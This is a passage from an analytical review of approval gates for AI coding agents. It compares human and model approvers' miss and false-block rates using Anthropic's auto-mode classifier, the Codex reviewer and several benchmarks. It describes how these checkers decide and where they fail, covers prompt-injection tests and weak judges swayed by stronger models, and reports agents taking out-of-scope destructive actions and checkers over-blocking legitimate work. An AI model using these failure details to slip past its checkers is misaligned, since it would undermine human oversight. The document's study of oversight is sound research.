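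Two earlier laboratory studies that Akhawe and Felt review support the suspicion that the test environment raised α for Anthropic's testers. In one, 46% of participants said they had clicked through a certificate warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In the other, 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those who had entered their own bank details rather than made-up ones did. In ordinary use, α may therefore be well below 86%.

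### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real sessions. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on.

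Harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. For example, each mode could have 100,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful, and the pipeline could flag all 24. If it also flagged 357 harmless manual sessions and 976 harmless auto-mode sessions, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes would be equally safe. This could happen if the pipeline flags attempts as well as completed actions, because a model approver that blocks more attempts would produce more sessions that look alarming but are harmless. If the pipeline instead flags more harmless sessions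 under manual approval, the true gap is wider than the reported one. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag or how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was still optional at the time. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If users do this, manual approval covers the sessions most able to cause production-level harm, which makes it look worse than it is. But Anthropic designed auto mode for people who would otherwise have switched prompts off, and if they delegate riskier work, the comparison understates the model approver's advantage. Auto-mode sessions may also run longer, which gives more chances for harm.

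The two modes differ in which commands reach the approver, so even a fair comparison of the modes would not isolate the difference between the approvers. Under manual approval, a user's broad allow-rules let commands run without a prompt, whereas auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules and sends the commands to the model. Some of the harm in the "manually approved" sessions may therefore have come from commands that no person was asked about. The result is in the same direction as that of the tester experiment, but the ratio of 2.6 to 1 does not estimate the ratio of the two approvers' error rates.

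Later records could give a better answer. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans but stayed optional for large organisations. Comparing how harm per session changed in these two groups, across all sessions and not just flagged ones, would remove much of the bias that comes from users choosing the mode themselves.

### Reports of damaged files

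Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public complaints about 13 agent products, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from issue pages on GitHub, a site where developers share code. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. The totals imply that 6 complaints involved both problems.

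In most of the 105 reports, the approver received no request, so there was nothing to misjudge. In a simulation, these cases belong in the gate's coverage, not in α. A better prompt would have helped only if it had persuaded users to leave approval switched on. Zhong and colleagues argue that people switch approval prompts off because there are so many of them, sometimes hundreds per session.

Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports (36%), but this is not the rate at which user review fails. People report damage, not the occasions when they read a prompt and clicked "no", so the total number of reviews is unknown. The collection also includes 83 weaknesses without any demonstrated harm. Some reports have more than one cause, and harness failures contributed to 218 reports and model failures to 168.

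### Officials who confirm an algorithm's score

High approval rates are also common among officials who can overrule an algorithm. Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be abused again. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officers accept its risk scores about 95% of the time, although they are trained to overrule a score when the evidence warrants it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study, so the figure may be out of date.

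The records for this system include some outcomes. About 8% of the women whom the system rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

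These outcomes show that harm often followed low scores, but they aren't enough to calculate the officers' α. That would require knowing how many scores were too low given the evidence at the time, and how many of those the officers raised. Police protection of women with higher scores also prevents some of the harm that would have shown those scores to be right.

Fear of repercussions, as well as inattention or trust, can lead approvers to accept nearly every result. In Polish job centres, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics in which clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Such an approver may see that a result is wrong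 and accept it anyway. In signal-detection terms, the personal risk of rejecting a result moves the threshold towards acceptance, and a clearer display would do little to move it back.

### A parole board said to refuse more when tired

The best-known record of tired decision-makers suggests that they refuse more often. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied Israeli judges ruling on prisoners' requests, mostly for parole. Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011) reports a sample of more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges over 50 days. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. If fatigue was the cause, tired judges had a higher β and a lower α than rested ones.

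Critics argued that the order of cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. This ordering would lower the success rate before a break even without fatigue, but it probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Even if every prisoner with a lawyer had gone first, the rate would have dropped only from 35% to 15%.

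Glöckner (2016) offered time management as another explanation. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will mostly issue quick refusals at the end of a session.

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed new data from the same courts for 2005 to 2008 and found a similar but weaker pattern. It persisted when they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer and when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that time management was the main cause. Two of the four researchers worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent replication. A modest effect of case order now seems more likely than none, but the original study's fall in approvals to nearly zero is a poor basis for a fatigue curve.

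Meier and colleagues also used the order of cases to estimate how parole decisions affected returns to prison. For each percentage-point increase in a prisoner's chance of parole, the chance of returning to prison by 2013 fell by 0.6 percentage points. If case order affected reoffending only through the judges' decisions, the extra refusals late in a session did not protect the public, so they look more like false rejections than added caution.

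The parole result need not conflict with the drift towards approval that developers report, because tired people may fall back on whichever response takes the least effort or feels safest. Refusing parole leaves things as they are, while approving a permission prompt is the quickest way to get back to work. No study has tested this explanation at an approval gate, but it suggests that simulated approvers should drift towards whichever response the gate makes easy.

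## Tests of language models as approvers

A language model can act as an approver in a product, where it makes the decision itself, or in a simulation, where it stands in for a person. In a product, its error rate matters. In a simulation, it should also make mistakes on the same requests as a person would. The two uses need separate evidence because a very accurate model would imitate a busy developer poorly, even though it would be a good approver in a product.

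### How a deployed checker decides

Anthropic's account of auto mode describes how Claude Code handles an action:

1. Fixed rules let some actions run at once, such as reading or searching files. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
2. Everything else goes to a classifier model, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the outputs of its tools.
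3. In a fast first stage, the classifier answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it doesn't object, the action runs.
4. If it objects, a second stage reads the same material, reasons in writing and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another route, until it reaches the cap on refusals.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty blocking rules, a list of exceptions and a description of what the user trusts. The classifier must treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user agrees to it, so a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise a mass deletion. Anthropic later gave the classifier extra facts, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code is about to go to a public site.

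OpenAI's Codex has a different design, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex runs most actions in a sandbox that restricts which files and network connections they can reach. A second agent reviews only the actions that need to run outside the sandbox. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected seven. The main agent then found a safer route in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

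According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. Yang and colleagues report that it reads shortened tool outputs and can look things up. A user can overrule a rejection, but according to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer may still refuse if its policy rules out an override.

### The developers' own figures

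Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, on the 52 real actions that had gone too far, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | β, ordinary calls | α, real overeager actions | α, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn objections, so it lowers β and raises α. On these figures, it overturned about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and about 11% of its correct objections. Sensitivity rose from 2.9 to 3.6, so the written reasoning did more than make the classifier more lenient.

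With only 52 actions, α could be anywhere from about 9% to 30% from sampling error alone. The sensitivities are also inflated, because the good actions were everyday calls and the bad ones came from a hand-picked set. A routine test run is easier to tell from a harmful deletion than a harmless deletion is.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

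Even at a β of 0.4% per action, a session with 100 harmless checked actions has about a 33% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial, and presents this as evidence that the checker is useful. But at this β, false blocks alone would produce the same figure if each session had 26 harmless checked actions.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which gives an α of 9.7%. Users had already approved the real requests, so the other 0.9% is an estimate of β only if those users were right, and some of them may have approved requests without checking them.

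### Requests that leave their limits unstated

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for jobs such as restarting services or deleting old files. Each request makes the user's aim clear but does not specify exactly which objects the agent may touch or how much risk it may take. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the bad actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

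Part of the reason was that the classifier doesn't check edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often edited a file to the same effect, and in the file-cleanup tasks 92.9% of the bad actions got through.

Most of the failures, though, came from the classifier, which accepted 70.3% of the bad actions it saw. It also rejected 31.9% of the good ones, so it blocked good and bad actions at nearly the same rate, and its sensitivity on these tasks was about zero. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose their tasks to be ambiguous.

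Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on three products late in 2026. The checker in Claude Code accepted 54% of out-of-scope actions and rejected 37% of authorised ones. The checker in Qwen Code, Alibaba's agent, accepted 80% and rejected 31%, and the one in Codex accepted 93% and rejected 10%. None of the three rejected out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

Using a stronger model did not consistently reduce misses. When Yang and colleagues sent the recorded requests to a stronger model from each vendor, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, which looks like a large gain.

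The gain came from the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refusing all 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code blocks an action when its checker returns no verdict, so every action flagged by the quick first stage was blocked. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. A test that reported only α would have shown a much better approver, even though its reasoning stage had stopped working. Tests of model approvers should count refusals separately from decisions.

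Yang and colleagues also tested nine models with the same checking procedure. Miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%. The setting that best separated good actions from bad still missed 29% of the bad ones and blocked 30% of the good ones. Adding tool outputs and details such as each object's owner left the overall miss rate at about 60% but reduced false blocks from 25% to 16%.

Most of the bad actions broke rules that the models had never seen and so couldn't apply. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence stating the permitted scope to each request, and had the products' own checkers judge the same actions again.

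| Checker | α, original request | β, original request | α, scope stated | β, scope stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 42% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 29% | 20% | 2% |

Both error rates fell, which a change of threshold can't achieve. Sensitivity rose from about zero to between 2.5 and 3.5. But the sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Few users would write out every limit so precisely, and the study didn't test partial or mistaken statements.

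Once a request stated its scope, more information did help. To cancel a job, an agent may give only the job's number, and the owner's name appears only in an earlier tool output. In the common procedure, models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't read those outputs and 4% when they could. Anthropic leaves tool outputs out because they can carry hostile instructions, and it found that including them along with the agent's messages worsened results on its own test set. The best choice probably depends on whether the limits are explicit enough for a checker to use the extra facts.

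Some of the remaining misses were actions that the checker recognised as poorly authorised but approved anyway. In one run with the scope stated, the Codex checker rated 76 of the 84 bad actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always saying that the action was small or reversible. The benchmark counts these approvals as errors. Being more lenient when less is at stake can be sensible, but a user who has set an explicit limit would probably expect the checker to enforce it.

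The same sentence affected the agents even more than the checkers. In 384 new runs with the scope stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action, so π fell to zero. A simulation that improves the request but holds π fixed will wrongly count safety that comes from the agent as the approver's.

The Claude Code checker was also inconsistent. It judged the same 24 bad actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Such a checker may therefore approve an action it has blocked if the action is resubmitted.

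### Models that read the actual call

The display can also leave out information the approver needs. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 models from nine vendors to judge 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a display built from the actual call.

The 30% figure is a poor measure of the models' judgement, because for several kinds of attack the description contained nothing suspicious. In one case it was identical to the description of a harmless action, so no approver could have told the two apart. When the full display put the mismatch in plain view, even the weakest model caught 90%, and model size hardly mattered. Cheaper models did about as well as their vendors' larger ones, except Google's, which caught 90% against the larger model's 100%.

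The full display also raised false rejections from zero to 16%, but mostly because of how the researchers had written the test. To avoid real content, they filled message bodies with text such as "report placeholder", which the display showed. Of 103 rejections of harmless requests, 88 cited the placeholder, and without those β would have been 2%. The models would still have caught 92% of attacks if every rejected attack whose explanation mentioned the placeholder had counted as a miss.

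### Rejecting good work

In other tests, model reviewers mostly err towards rejection. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models to judge computer-chip designs written in code. Each of 114 specifications came with one correct and one faulty design, and the models judged one design at a time. Together, they rejected correct designs 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. The table shows five of the 12 models, with the sensitivity calculated from each model's pair of rates.

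| Reviewer | α | β | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.9 |

GPT-4.1 looks better than Claude Haiku 5.5 if only false accepts are counted, but it rejected more than half of the correct designs. Reviewers often rejected correct designs because they misapplied a rule of the design language or applied a requirement that wasn't in the specification.

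Asking three of the models five times and taking the majority vote didn't help, because the five votes were identical on 93% to 94% of designs. Telling models to reason before giving a verdict helped the weaker reviewers a lot, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. The same instruction didn't help when the verdict still came first. This agrees with Anthropic's figures, in which a second stage that reasons before deciding removes most of the false alarms.

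Mahmud also compared real faults with artificial ones on the same 42 designs. Reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 artificial ones, so tests with planted errors may understate α. Anthropic's classifier likewise missed a larger share of the real overeager actions than of the synthetic leaks, though the two sets also differ in kind.

High false-reject rates can also come from bad labels and old models. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct programs and gave confident reasons that relied on unstated constraints. The average β was 41.9% with a prompt that asked only for a verdict and 60.7% with one that asked for more. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) repeated the test with newer reviewers, which rejected 14.9% and 20.3% of the same programs under the two prompts. On a set with audited labels, β was 10.6%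 and 16.0%. Many of the programs still in dispute turned out to be defective, and in a further check on correct programs β was 3.7% and 5.9%. The longer prompt made reviewers stricter each time, but the newer rates were all well below the original ones.

The agent's account of its work can push a model approver towards either approval or rejection. *Beyond Accuracy* tested five models on recommendations that were either right or broke one of the user's criteria, and always showed them the evidence. Longer accounts of how carefully the assistant had checked its work lowered the models' threshold for rejection but didn't make errors harder to notice. The models caught at least 99% of errors regardless of the account's length. In the most affected model, false rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while the two strongest models barely changed.

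Cai and colleagues found the opposite with questions about images, where a justification made most models more accepting. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since *Beyond Accuracy* told its models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewing scientific papers caught only a small fraction of 145 planted errors, and adding one sentence telling them to verify roughly doubled that fraction. A model approver's threshold seems to depend heavily on its prompt, so error rates measured under one prompt shouldn't be assumed to hold under another.

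### Approvers weaker than the agent

Companies often use a cheaper model to check a more capable one, and people may one day have to check agents that know far more than they do. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In one setup, a strong model chose an answer to a question and argued for it, and a judge, usually a weaker model, decided whether to agree. The judges found the strong model equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong.

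For an approver, this means that α equals 1 − β and sensitivity is zero. Such a judge can still look accurate. The strong model was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored the same.

The weak judges did better when a second strong model argued the other side. But on questions about an article normally shown only to the strong models, every judge did best when it was given the article instead of the models' arguments.

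Two years later, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer models on programming and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Judges again tended to endorse the stronger model's wrong answers after seeing only that model's argument. Adding a second copy of the stronger model as a critic cut false accepts by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairings and left false rejects roughly unchanged. A single critique gave most of the benefit.

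The critic had no overall effect in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and it made the judge check less. With one pair of models, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a second opinion can evidently replace an approver's own checking as well as inform it.

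The difference in general ability did not predict these results well. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, while the model it judged could solve 62.5%, yet it made good use of the critic. Models are also better at checking answers than at producing them, so an approver doesn't need to match the agent to be useful. Still, a larger gap generally makes oversight less reliable. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also discusses, estimated the chance of successful oversight at different capability gaps. Elasky and colleagues note that success fell as the overseen model grew stronger in all four games in that study.

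In a simulation, the gap should therefore reduce sensitivity (d′), which then determines α through α = Φ(t − d′). For example, an approver with a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 1 has an α and a β of 16% each. If a more capable agent halves the sensitivity, α rises to 50% at the same threshold. The approver can bring α back to 16% by becoming stricter, but β then rises to 50%. A simulation that raises α but ignores β and how a stricter threshold increases it would make weak approvers look better than they are.

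How much the gap reduces d′ depends on the kind of bad action. Spotting a wrong recipient in plain view takes little ability, as Kodathala and colleagues' cheaper models showed, so the gap should barely affect d′. If the relevant rule is missing from everything the approver reads, d′ is near zero even for a strong model. The gap matters most when the approver has to work something out, such as whether a program is correct.

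### Errors that agent and approver share

A model approver may also make the same mistake as the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, examined judge models that graded other models' answers against their own. Such a judge marks a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same one. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones.

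Suppose an approver answers four-option questions itself, is wrong 30% of the time, and accepts the agent's answer when it matches its own. If its errors are independent of the agent's and fall evenly on the three wrong options, then α, the share of the agent's wrong answers it accepts, is 10%. If it repeats half of the agent's mistakes, α is 50%. Its overall accuracy could be the same in both cases, so α has to be measured on that particular agent's mistakes rather than on a general benchmark.

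An approver model from another vendor may still make many of the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that errors overlapped substantially across more than 350 models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from this that using a different provider doesn't guarantee independent failures. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models specialised for grading. The language models' errors were correlated, and remained so when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher tier. The formula for two approvers with correlated errors therefore applies to pairs of models as well as pairs of people.

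All three products in Yang and colleagues' study used a checker from the same model family as the agent, and Qwen Code used the same model for both. This overlap may have contributed to the misses, but the missing rules explain so many of them that the study can't show how much the overlap mattered.

### Models in place of people

Experimenters who can't afford human approvers may use a weak language model instead, assuming that it will make roughly the same mistakes as a person. This assumption is most defensible when the person and the model lack the same information. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations between simulated customers and AI agents. Two models' satisfaction ratings correlated closely with the people's, at about 0.85 and 0.83.

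The models also shared the people's tendency to approve conversations in which the agent had failed the customer's task. Of the conversations that the people rated as satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample. In a larger set, 40.2% of tasks failed. Among the conversations passed by a model that rated only how the conversation felt, the failure rate was 32.7%. It was 20.0% when a model could read the tool calls and the goal, and had instructions to judge whether the agent had solved the problem. A model that can't see this evidence may therefore be a fair substitute for a person who can't see it either.

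Persuasion affects human and model judges similarly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments in which human judges, like model judges, were less accurate after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than after hearing a debate. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

But much of the human error at approval gates comes from not reading the request, and a model reads every request it receives. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the testers' catch rate fell as sessions went on, while the model blocked 89% of the commands throughout. A model that judges each request in a separate call, with no record of its earlier decisions, also can't become complacent when bad actions are rare.

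Models also tend to differ from people in their balance of errors. The people in Yan's experiment missed many bad actions but blocked few good ones. None of Mahmud's 12 reviewers showed this pattern. The one that missed the most faults, Llama 3.3 70B, also rejected 41% of the correct designs. A weak model chosen to match a human α could therefore have a β many times too high, which would make a gated agent seem to finish far less work than it would with human approvers. Models don't always err towards rejection, since the Codex checker in Yang and colleagues' test was lenient, but the causes were its policy and missing rules, not haste.

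Tests of simulated users also found differences from real people, although those users converse with agents and don't approve actions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real ones. The simulated users made tasks easier for the agent and gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction when it was warranted. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks, overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, and exposed different failures than tests with real users did.

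On this evidence, a weak model mostly makes different kinds of errors from a human approver. It can simulate what a person would conclude from a request they have read, but not whether they read it, how tired they are or how much they want the agent to finish. A better simulation would set those factors by rule and use the model only for the requests that the simulated person reads, giving it no more information than a person would have. If the simulated person accepts 70% of requests unread and the model has an α of 17% on the rest, the combined α is 75%. The false rejection rate falls to 30% of the model's original rate, which is also closer to how users behave.

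Such a combination still needs to be compared with people on individual requests, because two approvers can have the same α and miss entirely different actions. The commands in Wauters' game would be a good first test. Players often approved a script that sent data out and often blocked harmless clean-ups, and a model that stands in for them should make both mistakes.

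## Gated and ungated agents compared again with measured error rates

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them clearly dangerous, and a gate sends all 1,000 to an approver. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, α for clearly dangerous commands was 86.4% for people and 11% for the company's model approver. β is at most about 3% for Claude Code users, and it was 0.4% for the model approver on employees' ordinary calls.

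| Configuration | Dangerous actions that run | Good actions rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| No gate | 10 | 0 |
| Always-correct approver | 0 | 0 |
| Person | 8.6 | up to 30 |
| Model approver | 1.1 | 4 |
| Person and model must both accept | 1.0 | up to 34 |

An always-correct approver prevents ten dangerous actions and a real person prevents 1.4, so a simulation that assumes a perfect approver overstates the human gate's benefit about sevenfold. The same assumption overstates the model approver's benefit by only 12%.

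The difference can decide whether the gate is worth having. At the invented prices from the break-even example ($1,000 of harm per bad action, $20 per good action rejected and $1 per review), the ungated agent does $10,000 of harm. An always-correct approver would cut the total loss to $1,000, but with an approver who had the testers' α and a β of 3%, it would be about $10,230. The gate saves money at these prices only if β is below 1.8%. If each bad action did $10,000 of harm, the same gate would easily pay for itself.

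The sevenfold figure also depends on the testers' 86.4% miss rate, which the test environment may have raised. At the 12% miss rate of Wauters' players, who were looking for threats, only 1.2 of the ten would run, about as many as with the model. Assuming a perfect approver therefore makes a human gate look safer than it is by an amount that depends mainly on whether people read the prompts.

For Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs compared the same models with and without an approver. It ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which something the agent read contained malicious instructions. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time without approval and 5.8% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 69%. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode and never succeeded with it.

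The ungated Claude models were safer in this test than the gated OpenAI model because attacks rarely led them to propose a bad action. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model. The test also left out the protections that both companies build into their browser tools. But it shows that adding a gate can affect safety much less than the choice of agent does.

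### Actions outside the user's request

This comparison assumes that the ten bad actions exceed an ambiguous request, and it uses the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured for three products. No study has tested people on the same actions. The closest figures come from Yan's experiment, in which people who reviewed every action accepted 40% of the excess actions and rejected about 6% of the necessary ones. The losses below use the same prices but leave out the cost of review.

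| Approver | Out-of-scope actions that run | Good actions rejected | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No gate | 10 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Claude Code's checker | 5.4 | 366 | $12,700 |
| Codex's checker | 9.3 | 99 | $11,300 |
| Qwen Code's checker | 8.0 | 307 | $14,100 |
| People in Yan's experiment | 4.0 | 59 | $5,200 |

The model approver does far better than the person on clearly dangerous commands, but here the people do best and all three model checkers do worse than no gate. Yan's participants had little else to do and saw many excess actions, so a busy user would probably miss more. Yet even with an α of 86% and a β of 3%, the loss with a person would be about $9,200, still lower than with the checkers, because people reject so little good work.

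The checkers do badly because they reject good and bad actions at similar rates. A gate like this has much the same effect as using the agent less. It reduces losses only when the average action does more harm than good, and then it would be better not to use the agent at all. In the benchmark, 32% of the actions Claude Code submitted were out of scope. At that base rate, the checker would prevent nearly half of the harm, but the gated agent would still lose about $160 per proposal.

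The ranking changes again when the request states its limits. The checkers' error rates then imply that between 0.8 and 2.6 of the ten bad actions run, for a loss of $1,200 to $3,200. But the agents in Yang and colleagues' reruns also stopped proposing out-of-scope actions. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Users who state their limits less completely would probably gain less. Even so, an experiment that compares only approvers could miss the easier remedy of stating limits in the request.

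### Harm hidden in the tools an agent runs

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several approvers on harm that isn't visible in the command. In 102 tasks, a harmless-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin was always a mistake.

The paper's own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A model approver then reads a short report of what changed. If the approver accepts the changes, they stay, and if it rejects them, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

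| Configuration | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No approval, research harness | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Caper, research harness | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Auto mode, Claude Code | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper, Claude Code | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |

All four configurations used the same agent model, but the harness also affects the results, so only rows with the same harness can be compared fairly. With both harnesses, far less harm remained when the approver saw a command's effects, and the agent also finished more tasks safely.

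Much of the benefit was in β. Without the report, the same approver model allowed harm in 17.6% of dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of their safe twins. When a model had to predict the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. A test without safe twins would have ranked predicted effects above observed ones.

Caper's method can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so the researchers disabled network access. A malicious tool might also detect the test run and wait to attack until it is over. The benchmarks contained no such attacker.

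### The fatigue model refitted

Turan's simulated approver catches every dangerous action at first and 20% of them when fully tired. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If we keep Turan's straight-line decline but use the testers' rates, the catch rate becomes

r = max(0.05, 0.17 − 0.0024ℓ),

where ℓ is the number of requests the approver has already answered. The decline starts immediately and ends at the floor after 50 requests.

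Suppose the agent's 1,000 actions come in ten sessions of 100, with one dangerous action at a random point in each. The table shows what happens as the gate sends fewer requests while still sending every dangerous action. The last column gives the share of dangerous actions the gate must send to do better than asking about everything.

| Requests per session | Average catch rate | Dangerous actions that run, of 10 | Coverage needed |
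|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 8.1% | 9.2 | – |
| 50 | 11.1% | 8.9 | 73% |
| 20 | 14.7% | 8.5 | 55% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 8.3 | 49% |

Cutting requests from 100 to 20 per session nearly doubles the catch rate, but 85% of dangerous actions still run. With Turan's original curve and a capacity of 25, the same cut would reduce the number of dangerous actions executed from 4.4 to zero.

The rule for adding requests hardly changes. In Turan's model, an extra request near the start of a long session reduces safety if it is less than 0.8 times as likely to be bad as the others. In the refitted model, the threshold is 0.71 (0.12/0.17). Turan's advice to ask selectively therefore still holds, but the benefit is much smaller.

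Flooding an approver with requests also matters less under the refitted curve. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind harmless ones, and the gate escalates 88% of routine actions. The attack never succeeds against a fresh approver, but it succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A gate that escalates 26% of routine actions keeps the success rate at zero until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. With the refitted curve, the attack succeeds 83% of the time without a flood, and a flood can add at most 12 percentage points.

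The fit rests on several assumptions:

- Fatigue caused the whole decline, although the two rates come from different people.
- The decline is a straight line from the first request to the fiftieth. Anthropic published only two approximate rates, which would fit many other curves, including one with the warm-up phase that Zhang and colleagues model.
- The approver never recovers during a session.
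- The catch rate doesn't depend on how common bad actions are. A selective gate sends a higher share of them, which may make people more alert.
- People leave the prompts on. Asking less often could also increase the gate's coverage if fewer users then switched them off.

The assumption about alertness may matter most. In Wolfe's luggage searches, raising the share of images with a target from 1% to 10% moved searchers' threshold by 0.47 standard deviations. If the gate sent ten requests per session, including the dangerous one, a shift of this size would raise the catch rate from 16% to about 30%, and seven of the ten dangerous actions would still run.

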